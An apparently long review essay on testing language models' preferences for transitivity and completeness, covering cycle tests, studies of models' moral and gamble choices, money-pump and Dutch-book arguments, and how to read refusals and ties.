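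The mixture standard can reject choice rates that fit a majority ranking, so it is not always the most lenient standard. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. Its majority choices rank A first, B second and C third. But its rates for choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, and no mix of rankings can produce a total above 2.

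*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion to the paper by Regenwetter and colleagues, recommends abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of individual preferences. This is sound advice for a psychologist who wants to know whether someone has rankings, but an evaluator may still care about majority cycles because, whatever their cause, they leave a recruiter without a clear winner.

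### How psychologists misread a famous cycle

The best-known evidence that people have cyclic preferences comes from an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. People may choose the bigger prize when they compare neighbouring gambles, because the chances look alike, but switch to the safer gamble when they compare the first with the last, because the difference in chances is obvious. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to cycles, and asked each of them about every pair 20 times.

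Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the choices of six of the eight participants did not fit a mix of rankings, but only one participant's choices deviated by more than chance could explain. Iverson and Falmagne had already found in 1985 that just one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still cited the experiment as a demonstration of irrational choice.

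They then repeated it with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, which gave 54 data sets. Two of these, both from the same student, violated the mixture rule significantly. At a 5 per cent error rate, chance alone would produce nearly three. Those two data sets contained 29 and 46 cycles, but twelve others contained more than 29 and still passed the test, six of them with choice rates that fitted a mix of rankings exactly. In simulations with 20 answers per pair, the test caught 76.6 per cent of randomly generated violations, so the passes weren't merely due to a weak test.

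Passing doesn't prove that the students had rankings, though. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice also passes, since three rates of 50 per cent add up to 1.5. The replication removes most of the evidence for cycles in these gambles, but it doesn't show that people's preferences are stable.

### Moral choices without sampling error

Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling error by reading exact answer probabilities from five models. They used six sets of short scenes, ranging from severe to mild. Each set had one scene for each of seven kinds of moral violation, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. In one scene a boy throws rocks at cows, and in another a former general says publicly that he would never buy an American product. The model had to name the worse scene in each of the 21 possible pairs in a set. Each model judged every set in two presentation orders, which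 makes 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

The researchers applied three tests. A model passes the first, weak stochastic transitivity, if a single ranking predicts its more probable answer for every pair. It passes the second if it follows that ranking with a probability of at least 90 per cent on every pair. It passes the third if a mix of rankings could produce its probabilities. Wasson and colleagues call this last one a general random utility model. It is broader than the models of Thurstone and of Bradley and Terry because it lets the scores shift from answer to answer.

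| Model | One ranking, followed at least half the time | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | A mix of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

These pass rates understate how coherent the models' choices are. Using exact probabilities removes sampling error, but the tests leave no margin for near-ties. A model that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 50.1 per cent of the time fails the first test, although it is almost indifferent among the three options. The mixture test can fail even a model with a clear ranking. If a model chooses A over B with probability 0.99, B over C with 0.99 and C over A with 0.05, the sum is 2.03, which exceeds the limit of 2. At least twice, GPT-5.2 met the 90 per cent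 standard on a set where it failed the mixture test. Human data counted as a failure only if they broke the rule by a statistically significant amount, so the human and model results are not comparable.

Presentation order has a more damaging effect. Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking or the list of violations for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scene set. In Grok's fourth set, physical harm dropped from the worst violation to the second least bad. Even GPT-5.2, the steadiest model, had matching results on only three of six sets.

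A habit of picking the first option can produce a consistent ranking even when the model has no preference. If the evaluator always asks "A or B", "A or C" and "B or C", a model with this habit answers A, A and B, which ranks the options A, B, C. If the order within each pair is reversed, the ranking becomes C, B, A. Consistent answers from only one order are therefore weak evidence of a preference.

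The researchers switched off reasoning in all five models because they can't read these probabilities after a model has reasoned, so the results describe immediate reactions. Reasoning weakened the letter habit in Won and colleagues' tests, so the same models might fail less if they could reason first.

### What averaging creates and hides

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, as most evaluators do. After averaging, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. Gemini passed the mixture test on average even though it had failed it on every individual set. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking doesn't match any ranking the model produced on a single set.

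Averaging over the two orders cancels position bias, but averaging over the six sets of scenes is harder to defend because the sets contain different options. A model can judge that throwing rocks at cows is worse than cheating at cards without judging that harm is always worse than unfairness. The averaged ranking orders seven abstract categories that the models never compared.

Averaging can also produce a cycle from two coherent sets of answers. Wasson and colleagues give this example:

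| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Ranking A, B, C |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | Ranking B, C, A |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle |

With the mixture test, by contrast, the average must pass if every set passes, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. But the average can also pass when the sets fail. For example, if a model's preferences cycle in one direction in half the conditions and in the opposite direction in the rest, its average rates are all 50 per cent, which looks like indifference.

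### Several rankings inside one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* treats cycles as a clue to what has been combined in a model's averaged preferences. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. They judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life.

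The researchers first tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain the answers. For each triad, they measured how far P(AC) fell short of the strong rule, then averaged the shortfalls. To see how large a shortfall noise would produce, they fitted the best single-ranking account of each model's answers, without assuming a particular noise formula, and generated 1,000 artificial data sets from it. The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task. The same was true within each fixed combination of wording and order, so averaging over prompts did not cause the difference. One violation was a majority cycle in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

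Several of these models, including DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B, reasoned before they answered. Reasoning first evidently doesn't guarantee a single ranking, at least in models with up to 35 billion parameters.

The size of the effect varied widely. On the car dilemmas, OLMo's typical shortfall exceeded the expected one by about 9 percentage points, and GPT-OSS's by less than 3. On city populations, the excess for Qwen 3.6 35B was 0.02 points. With enough answers, a test will detect departures from a single ranking that are too small to matter.

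The paper's conclusion that no single ranking can explain the violations, whatever the noise, is too strong, because the strong rule holds only when the noise is equally large for every option. Suppose A's score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C stay very close to 1 and 0. The model will choose B over C almost every time but A over C only 75 per cent of the time. This breaks the strong rule, even though the order A, B, C never changes and there is no cycle. A model could easily have such scores if it is unsure about some options and certain about others. The violations rule out the simplest noise models, but a majority cycle such as GPT-OSS's is needed to rule out this one as well.

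To explain the violations, the researchers fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each answer, the model first draws ranking k with probability πₖ, then chooses according to the scores in that ranking, with some allowance for pure coin-flipping. The overall probability is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ Pₖ(i over j).

This is Condorcet's election inside a single model, which the researchers call a "parliament of thoughts". They suggest, plausibly, that it arises because models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many different raters.

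On the car dilemmas, the fitted mixture was equivalent to nearly five equally weighted rankings for DeepSeek-R1 and just one for Gemma 4 31B. Human answers to the same dilemmas split into three rankings. One that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59 per cent of the answers, and one that protects doctors and executives accounted for 26 per cent. The mixture usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, and improved predictions most on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

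A second ranking need not reflect a second set of values. The fit for DeepSeek-R1 on city populations included a dominant ranking that put Denver 41st among the 50 cities and two minor ones that put it third in the country. Denver is actually 19th. These rankings conflict because the model has inconsistent information about populations, and it could be equally confused about the facts behind a moral choice.

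The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. If combined rankings caused all of them, a model with only one ranking should pass the first test. A single ranking fit Gemma 4's choices on the car dilemmas, but its excess shortfall there was larger than that of GPT-OSS, whose choices needed nearly four. Something else must contribute to Gemma 4's violations, possibly noise that differs between options. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items, and that nobody has yet checked the inferred rankings against the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

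### Tversky's gambles, put to language models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, found very few cycles. They gave three sets of Tversky's gambles and two newer sets to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, in six formats, and collected 60,000 choices. For each combination, they computed Bayes factors comparing the data's support for a transitivity rule with its support for a model that permits any choice rates. They counted a factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence of a violation, one above 3.16 as substantial support for the rule, and anything in between as inconclusive. Of 600 Bayes factors, 11 indicated a violation, ten of the mixture rule and one of weak transitivity.

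All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which developers have trained to follow requests, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Random answers pass the mixture test, so the difference is more likely due to the base models answering closer to chance than to this training damaging coherence.

A larger study by the same three researchers, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026), supports that reading. It covers 20 open-weight models and uses exact probabilities. Base models passed the mixture test in an average of 28.5 of 30 conditions, against 24.9 for instruct models. Instruct models did better on weak transitivity, with 24.4 against 19.9 for base models. Raising the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities towards 50 per cent, also raised the pass rate on the mixture test from 25.2 to 28.1, so an evaluator who reports only that test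 may favour indecisive models.

These models produced 330 cyclic triads out of 6,000. In 222 of them, the model preferred the bigger prize between similar gambles and the better odds between dissimilar ones, as Tversky expected of people. The other 108 showed the opposite pattern. Sampling error can't explain the imbalance, because there was no sampling. However, one model, Qwen 3 30B, produced 54 of the 222. The researchers report that violations are far more common in these models than in people, but they again compare exact tests of the models with tests of people that allow for chance.

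When the researchers gave each of 12 models a record of its last ten choices, average passes on weak transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30. The result also depended heavily on the order of the questions, so an evaluator should ask each question in a fresh conversation.

### Testing a suspected cycle

These results suggest a procedure for an evaluator who suspects that a model has a cyclic preference.

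1. **Screen.** Ask about each pair 20 times in each order, in at least two wordings that mean the same thing. If the model answers without reasoning and its provider reveals token probabilities, read those instead and skip the repeats. For a model that reasons first, there is no substitute for repeated answers.

2. **Test each condition before averaging.** Look for a ranking or a cycle separately in each order and each wording. A cycle that appears in only one order probably comes from the question. One that appears only in the pooled data may come from averaging, and so may a ranking that appears only there.

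3. **Collect fresh answers.** For each triad that looks cyclic in every condition, ask about each of the three pairs 100 more times per condition. Picking the worst triads and then testing them on the same answers would repeat the problem with Tversky's eight volunteers.

4. **Test for a majority cycle.** Accept the cycle if each of its three preferences wins at least 59 of the 100 new answers. A fair coin does that well about 4 per cent of the time, and since all three preferences must reach the mark, the risk of a false alarm for one triad is no higher. With ten triads to test, the mark should rise to 64. A threshold of 59 will catch about 98 per cent of cycles in which each true rate is 70 per cent, but only about a quarter of those at 60 per cent. Cycles that faint rarely justify the cost of finding them.

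5. **Add up the three rates.** If the total is 2 or less, the model may be switching between coherent rankings, and the next step is to find out what triggers the switch. With 100 answers per pair, chance can add roughly 0.15, so only a total above about 2.15 rules out a mix of rankings. To judge a whole set of options at once, the evaluator needs a joint test such as the Bayes factors that Song and colleagues used.

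6. **Average last.** Pool only the conditions that gave the same result, and publish the separate results next to the average, along with the size of any violation.

A triad that passes the fourth step in every order and wording is a real majority cycle. Whether that cycle is also an error depends on what the model was choosing between and why.

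## Deciding whether a preference cycle is an error

Statistical tests can establish that a model's choices are cyclic. To call the cycle an error, an evaluator also needs a reason to think that no rational agent could have such preferences. The usual reason is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

### Three contracts and sixty dollars

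*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a university dean and three job contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank costs only $500, but prefers C to A because $1,000 is too much to give up for rank. The candidate starts with A, and the dean proposes three trades.

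| The candidate hands over | The candidate receives | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| A and $20 | C | $20 |
| C and $20 | B | $40 |
| B and $20 | A | $60 |

Each trade replaces a contract with one the candidate prefers, so the candidate accepts them all. The candidate ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

A candidate who knew the whole scheme in advance could escape it by backward induction, working out the last choice first. Someone holding B would pay $20 for A, so trading C for B would leave the candidate with A and $60 poorer. The candidate would rather stop at C, and so pays $20 to move from A to C and stops there, which is an ordinary purchase. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the dean, and adds that losing money to someone who knows more than you need not be irrational.

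In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2000) found a pump that does work on agents who look ahead, provided the exploiter is persistent. But he assumed that agents would keep trusting their own future rationality even after making an irrational choice. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoided that assumption by using offers where the choice reached by backward induction always ends the dealing. Gustafsson's book presents a pump of this kind in which the exploiter asks for the money first. The candidate again holds A and knows all the offers in advance.

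| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 to keep A | Dealing ends with A, $20 poorer | The dean offers B |
| Swap A for B | Dealing ends with B | The dean offers C |
| Swap A for C | Dealing ends with C | Dealing ends with A, nothing paid |

The candidate would swap A for C if offered the trade. Refusing B therefore leads to C, and the candidate would take B because it prefers B to C. Refusing to pay the $20 therefore leads to B, and the candidate would rather pay $20 and keep A. So the candidate pays to keep a contract it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. If adding a penny to every option leaves the preferences unchanged, a longer list of offers can raise the opening payment above $1 million.

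### What each objection denies

Gustafsson spells out the premises, which makes it possible to see what a critic has to reject.

| Premise | How a critic could reject it |
|---|---|
| It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could keep for free | Few critics do |
| Agents predict their own later choices and take them into account | Claim that an agent with a cycle can't predict what it will do |
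| Any strict preference is worth some small payment | Refuse to pay for anything |
| Only the options still open should affect a choice | Stick to a plan made earlier |
| The series of offers could happen | Claim that an option changes when the alternatives change |
| Preferences that would force an irrational choice in one possible situation are irrational in every situation | Point out that no such dean exists |

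The dean can't pump an agent that never pays for anything. But the agent could give up anything it cares about instead of money, and an agent that would give up nothing to get A instead of B hardly seems to prefer A. The objection still has force for language models. Nobody can pump a model whose stated preferences never affect what it does, and several of the experiments on effort found that models did no better work for outcomes they claimed to prefer.

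Gustafsson answers critics who say that such deans are rare by arguing that rationality shouldn't depend on luck. A cycle can also waste computing time when there is no dean. A system that deliberates by switching to any option it prefers to its current favourite will go from A to C to B and back to A, then repeat the cycle.

The most serious objection is that the candidate could stick to a plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. The candidate resolves at the start to refuse every offer, does so, and keeps A for free. Gustafsson asks what happens when the dean offers C, which the candidate prefers to A. If the candidate refuses while still preferring C, the refusal is irrational at that moment. If making the plan changed the candidate's preferences, the cycle is gone, which rather supports the view that the cycle was a fault. If the plan made it impossible to accept, the candidate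 had an extra option at the start, and the dean can choose a situation where that option is missing or expensive.

The candidate might instead value keeping to its plans as an end in itself. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since having made a plan is no reason to follow it. This is the least convincing of the replies, because many people value keeping their resolutions, and a developer could train a system to do the same without contradiction. Gustafsson concedes that the reply restricts what an agent may rationally want, which goes beyond testing for consistency. An evaluator who doesn't want to judge a system's goals can't use this reply, but can check whether the system also values keeping to its plans in other situations.

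The argument targets the agent's preferences, not its behavior in a particular deal. A model that turns the dean down in a role-played negotiation has made a sensible trading decision, but its preferences may still form a cycle.

Transitivity also covers ties, and a small charge can turn a violation involving a tie into a full cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but considers A and C equally good. If A now costs $1, and the agent still prefers A to B but now prefers C to A, the preferences form a cycle. Critics answer that a dollar may not be enough to decide between A and C. Someone torn between free trips to Austin and Boston may remain torn when one of them costs $1, which suggests that they have no settled preference between the trips rather than considering them equally good.

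### When "better than" goes round in a circle

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued since the 1990s that "better than" may not be transitive. If they are right, a system could choose the better option in every comparison and its preferences could still form a cycle.

Their best-known cases involve pain. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a year of torture has an intensity of 100. Most people would think it worse to suffer pain one-tenth weaker for two years, and worse again to suffer pain another tenth weaker for four years. After 44 such steps, the intensity is below 1, perhaps a mild itch, and the itch lasts about 18 trillion years. If "worse than" is transitive, the itch must be worse than the torture, but many people think no amount of itching could be.

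Temkin explains the cycle by proposing that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration can outweigh a small difference in intensity between two similar pains, but not the difference between torture and an itch. Temkin presents the case as a conflict between convictions, at least one of which we must reject, while Rachels is more willing to reject transitivity.

One response is that nobody can imagine 18 trillion years, so intuitions about the itch deserve little trust. Another is that one of the 44 steps must be wrong, although that means drawing a sharp line between two nearly identical pains. The philosopher John Broome argued that "better than" is transitive by its meaning, just as "taller than" is. Temkin denies that "better than" works like "taller than".

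A money-pump argument can't settle this dispute. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) compares such arguments to knowing a bad tree by its bad fruit, since they judge attitudes by their consequences. Temkin could grant that the consequences are bad and still deny that any of the judgements about pain is false. Jordan Howard Sobel also keeps these issues separate. Sobel maintained in 1997 that certain cyclical preferences can be reasonable, and later asked in *Money Pumps* when they would make their holder exploitable.

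This defence applies to few of the cycles that researchers have found in models. Tversky's gambles also change in small steps, but they can be ranked by average winnings, which rise from $1.46 for the riskiest gamble to $1.83 for the safest. If a model says that it wants to win as much as possible on average, it makes a mistake every time it chooses the gamble with the bigger prize from two neighbouring ones, and an evaluator can show this without a money pump.

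### Menus and finer descriptions

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who would like an apple and takes one if the bowl holds two, but leaves the last one because taking it would be rude. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but the guest learns something about the host from the offer. Neither person is confused, and a model can likewise learn something about a situation from the options in a question, even when there are only two.

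Pairwise comparisons alone can produce a cycle in this way. In a case from Broome that Gustafsson also discusses, a traveller prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home to avoid the mountains would be cowardly. The cycle disappears once the description of staying at home specifies whether it is cowardly. The traveller then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home out of cowardice.

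Unfortunately, the same method can explain away any cycle. If we describe every option as "A when the alternative was B", no option appears in two questions, so no set of answers can be cyclic. Broome's solution was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a similar rule. The traveller may rationally care about whether a choice is cowardly, but not about the mere fact that Rome was the alternative.

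The limit is also a reply to the claim that the dean could not make these offers. Nobody can offer a choice between mountaineering and "home when the only alternative is Rome", because once mountaineering is offered, Rome is no longer the only alternative. But someone could offer a choice between mountaineering and a stay at home that involves no cowardice. If the traveller still chooses mountaineering, the preferences are cyclic again and the money pump works.

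Followers of Hume hold that reason can demand consistency but can't criticise ends. Broome concluded, awkwardly for them, that the demand for consistency has no content until somebody decides which differences are worth caring about. Any evaluator who tries to separate errors from ends risks the same problem. A reasonable way out is to let the system decide, as with reworded questions, by asking which differences matter to it and then holding it to the answer. The drawback is that a system that sincerely cared which letter labelled an option would count as having a very strange end, whereas Broome would call it irrational.

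### A different reason in every comparison

Suppose a model ranks three job applicants on three criteria and recommends whoever is stronger on two of them.

| Criterion | Strongest | Middle | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| Technical test | Ben | Chloe | Ana |
| References | Chloe | Ana | Ben |

The model prefers Ana to Ben for her experience and references, Ben to Chloe for his experience and test result, and Chloe to Ana for her test result and references. All three explanations are true, and any one of them would probably satisfy a recruiter.

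Describing the options more finely doesn't justify the cycle here. Ana's experience, test result and references are the same whoever she is up against, so a finer description could add only her rival's name. If the model agrees that a rival's name is no reason to prefer a candidate, the cycle is an error by its own standard. The traveller's case is different because the alternative changes what it means to stay at home.

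If a model's explanation for the cycle is that an option changes depending on its alternative, an evaluator can test this by writing the change into the option's description ("stay at home, having already proved your courage") and repeating all three comparisons. If the cycle disappears, the original questions were not about the same three options.

The evaluator should also check that the reasons the model gives affect its choices. If the model cites Ana's experience, the evaluator can give Ben the same experience and ask again. If the model still picks Ana but now cites only her references, it may have been relying on them all along, or it may be inventing reasons to suit its choice. Giving Ben equally good references too should show which.

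### Several rankings, many conversations

A cycle can also come from a system that has several coherent rankings, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* suggests many models do. Suppose a system has the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, all equally likely, and the dean offers it the original three trades. If it draws one ranking and keeps it throughout, it never accepts all three. It ends with its favourite contract and pays at most $40. If it draws a new ranking for each offer, it accepts each trade with probability two-thirds, so it has a 30 per cent chance of accepting all three and paying $60 for the contract it started with. If the dean repeats every refused offer, the system will eventually accept all three.

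The mistake is to change rankings in the middle of a decision for no reason, and none of the three rankings itself contains an error. New information or a change in circumstances, like the professor's change of building, would be a reason.

A group can produce a preference cycle without any member making a mistake, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies this to labelers, the people who compare a model's answers during training. A reward model, which learns to score answers from those comparisons, cannot reproduce the cycle because scores always form a ranking. Developers who train on the scores therefore settle the labelers' disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

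Blame is harder to assign when an AI's preferences differ between separate conversations. An AI acting for one user could buy C from a trader in one conversation, B in another and A in a third, preferring each trade it makes. Rabinowicz describes pragmatic arguments of this sort as ones in which the exploiter "doesn't know more than the agent herself". A trader who can see all three conversations knows more than the AI does in any one of them, so the loss doesn't show that the AI reasoned badly in any of them.

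The user still loses the money. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* observes that delegating a decision to a model also delegates authority to its preferences. A company that gives thousands of conversations access to one account resembles a firm whose buyers have different tastes and never speak to each other. The fault is in that arrangement, and the company can fix it by keeping a shared record of trades or by writing one ranking into the instructions.

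Evaluators face the same ambiguity when they ask every question in a fresh conversation, as they should when testing for noise. The cycle they find belongs to the model as a whole and may not occur within any single conversation. Before attributing an error to one reasoner, they should also ask the model all three questions in one conversation, in several orders. Andrews proposes giving the model a fixed role and testing consistency within it, because it isn't clear that different roles should agree. Within a role, Andrews counts inconsistent answers to paraphrases of the same question as violations. This standard is sensible for a product that people rely on, even if no single conversation contains an error.

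### Pumps and Dutch books against language models

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. It exploits inconsistent probabilities, much as a money pump exploits cyclic preferences. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch books and money pumps*, apply both to language models. By Andrews's account, they observe that models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences are directly exploitable, and they repair these faults by processing the models' outputs afterwards. Once an evaluator has established a cycle, designing a pump for it is routine, so the pump adds evidence only if the model actually makes the trades. Any repair of a three-way cycle must change at least one of the model's answers, and consistency alone doesn't determine which, so whoever designs the repair is partly choosing the model's preferences.

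In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how much money a bettor could extract from a model. They showed 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. In one especially incoherent case, the model gave 40 per cent for a small fall, 38.33 per cent for a small rise, and 81.67 per cent for either. Suppose each bet pays $100 if it wins. The bettor buys the bets on a fall and a rise from the model for $78.33 in total, and sells it the bet on either for $81.67. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps $3.34.

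The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 per cent of the total stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 per cent for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the profit tenfold. Nobody traded on these forecasts, so the profits measure incoherence, not real losses. Economists have similar indices for the money a trader could extract from inconsistent purchases.

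Describing the outcomes more finely doesn't remove the inconsistency in these forecasts, because "a small fall or a small rise" covers the same returns as the two separate ranges. However, Andrews and Sarkar put each question to a separate session, to imitate users who share no context, so each session might have had a coherent forecast that differed from the others. The Dutch book still shows that the model's forecasts are unreliable as a set, which is what matters to anyone who combines them.

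### Which cycles the arguments condemn

The money pump argument is strong against a preference cycle when the cycle occurs within one conversation, the system describes each option the same way in every comparison, and it would give something up to act on each preference. An evaluator can call such a cycle an error of reasoning without criticising the system's goals. The cycle among job applicants meets these conditions if the model uses those preferences to make hiring decisions. If the model only gives advice, the argument doesn't apply, but the model still makes an error if it claims to be identifying the best candidate.

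The arguments don't show that the traveller's cycle is an error, because the cycle disappears when the options are described in a way the traveller has reason to accept. They also don't show an error within any single conversation when the cycle exists only between conversations. A system that values keeping its plans can escape the money pump, but whether it may rationally do so depends on whether an evaluator may criticise ends at all. Philosophers still disagree about whether the judgements behind the cycle from torture to itching are mistaken, so an evaluator who finds that cycle in a model should report the disagreement instead of marking the model wrong.

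## Interpreting refusals, ties and missing preferences

A model asked to choose between two job applicants might pick each about half the time, or reply that it can't choose. An evaluator who records either result as a tie assumes completeness, the rule that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or ranks them as equally good. Many decision theorists deny that rationality requires completeness, and some AI researchers deliberately train systems to violate it.

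### Four reasons for not choosing

| Explanation | What it means for Ana and Ben | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model ranks Ana higher but won't compare named people | Remove the names, or ask for a separate score for each applicant |
| Indifference | The model considers them equally good | Make one of them slightly better, which should settle the choice |
| Ignorance | The model thinks one is better but can't tell which | Supply the missing facts |
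| No ranking | The model knows all it needs to know, and considers neither applicant better nor the two equally good | Supply the facts, then make one slightly better, which should not settle the choice |

An AI system that refuses can still have a definite ranking. In the donation experiment by Slama and colleagues, refusals were more common for low-ranked entities, so an evaluator who discards refusals may also discard evidence about preferences.

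*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* notes that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or say that they are picking at random. Its statistical model covers this behaviour with a coin-toss rate α:

P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α) × the Bradley–Terry probability.

With α at 0.4, even an overwhelming preference produces the preferred answer only 80 per cent of the time. That may be good enough for predicting choices. However, each ranking uses a single α for all pairs, even though a model may refuse to compare two people's lives but readily compare two jokes.

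Models can be allowed to answer that they can't decide, but they use that answer badly. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models incomplete records of other agents' preferences and asked questions that the records sometimes couldn't answer. Some missing comparisons can be inferred by transitivity from a chain of recorded ones, but if no chain connects two items, the agent's preference between them can't be determined. The models did much worse on the unanswerable questions, with accuracy near zero in several settings. When they compared bundles of goods, all four nearly always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even if it held only that item and the other bundle held 20.

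Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unanswerable questions about chains, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 started choosing it even when the record did settle the question. These experiments concern reasoning about someone else's preferences, so models may report their own more accurately. An evaluator can check this by mixing in control questions that ask the model to choose between $10 and $5, choose between two $10 notes, and say which of two sealed boxes is heavier. A model that answers "can't decide" when offered $10 or $5 is overusing the option.

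### The small-improvement test

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the owner of the album prefers neither. If the two were equally good, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the matter, because

egg + $1 ≻ egg ∼ album

implies that the egg and the dollar together are better than the album. Most people would find the choice no easier with the dollar. They therefore did not consider the egg and the album equally good, and they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. With two pots of $10 each, by contrast, an extra dollar in either pot decides the choice at once.

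Language models need a statistical version of the test, since improving A slightly, to A+, may change their answers only slightly even when A and B are tied. In a random utility model with equal noise, a tie between A and B means that A+ should beat B as often as it beats A. If A+ wins 95 per cent of the time against A but only 52 per cent against B, a tie is a poor explanation for an even split between A and B. As with any even split, the evaluator should check each presentation order separately.

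Ignorance can produce the same numbers. Someone who doesn't know which of two towns is larger still won't know after one of them gains a resident, even though they know that town has grown. So the small-improvement test rules out a tie but doesn't show that a ranking is missing.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre to distinguish ignorance from the lack of a ranking. A student must either join the Free French to fight the Nazis or stay at home with his elderly mother. He could know precisely what he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, and still find neither choice better. A minority of philosophers reply that one choice is better and the student can't tell which. An evaluator can't refute that view, but can at least state the relevant facts in the question and see whether the model starts to choose consistently.

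The evaluator can also increase the improvement until it settles the choice. If the model starts to choose the egg only when it comes with $3,000, and the album only when it comes with $5,000, then the model has no preference over a wide range of prices, and any single exchange rate between the two would be falsely precise.

### What a forced choice conceals

Suppose a model chooses A+ over A 99 per cent of the time, but splits its answers evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. An evaluator who asks about each pair equally often and fits the Bradley–Terry model will get scores of about 0.74 for A+, 0 for B and −0.74 for A. These scores imply that the model chooses A+ over B 68 per cent of the time, and B over A equally often. The model's answers show neither preference, but the fitting procedure produces both because it has to put B somewhere on the same scale as A and A+.

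The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues use can avoid this by giving B much more noise than A and A+, but it would then predict that the AI system chooses an improved version of B only slightly more often than B itself. If the system reliably chooses the improved version, that explanation fails too. Testing improvements to both options is therefore worth the extra questions.

A mixture of rankings could produce the whole pattern. Suppose the model ranks both versions of A above both versions of B half the time, and both versions of B above both versions of A the other half. Both rankings put A+ above A, so the model always chooses A+ over A, but it chooses A+ over B only half the time. Economists often represent incomplete preferences similarly, using several utility functions and counting one option as preferred only if every function ranks it higher.

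Many AI systems can't represent a missing preference. Wang gives the example of a self-driving car that combines safety, comfort and progress into a single score and takes the route with the best one. The car therefore ranks any two routes or treats them as tied, whatever its engineers intended. Programming it to list every option that no other option beats on all counts wouldn't separate hard choices from easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on that list, because the cake is better in one respect, even though the choice between them is easy. Wang treats language models separately, since they can at least say that a choice is hard.

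Two of the studies that report on the "completeness" of language models measure something else. Mazeika and colleagues use average confidence as a proxy. If a model picks one option in 18 of 20 answers, its confidence on that pair is 90 per cent. GPT-4o averaged 90.3 per cent, while a simulated model that answered at random averaged 58.7 per cent. The random model scores above 50 per cent because 20 random answers rarely split exactly ten to ten. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* instead measures the probability that the model's next token is one of the labels offered, such as "A" or "B". The paper acknowledges that this differs from the traditional axiom and describes it as staying within the given options.

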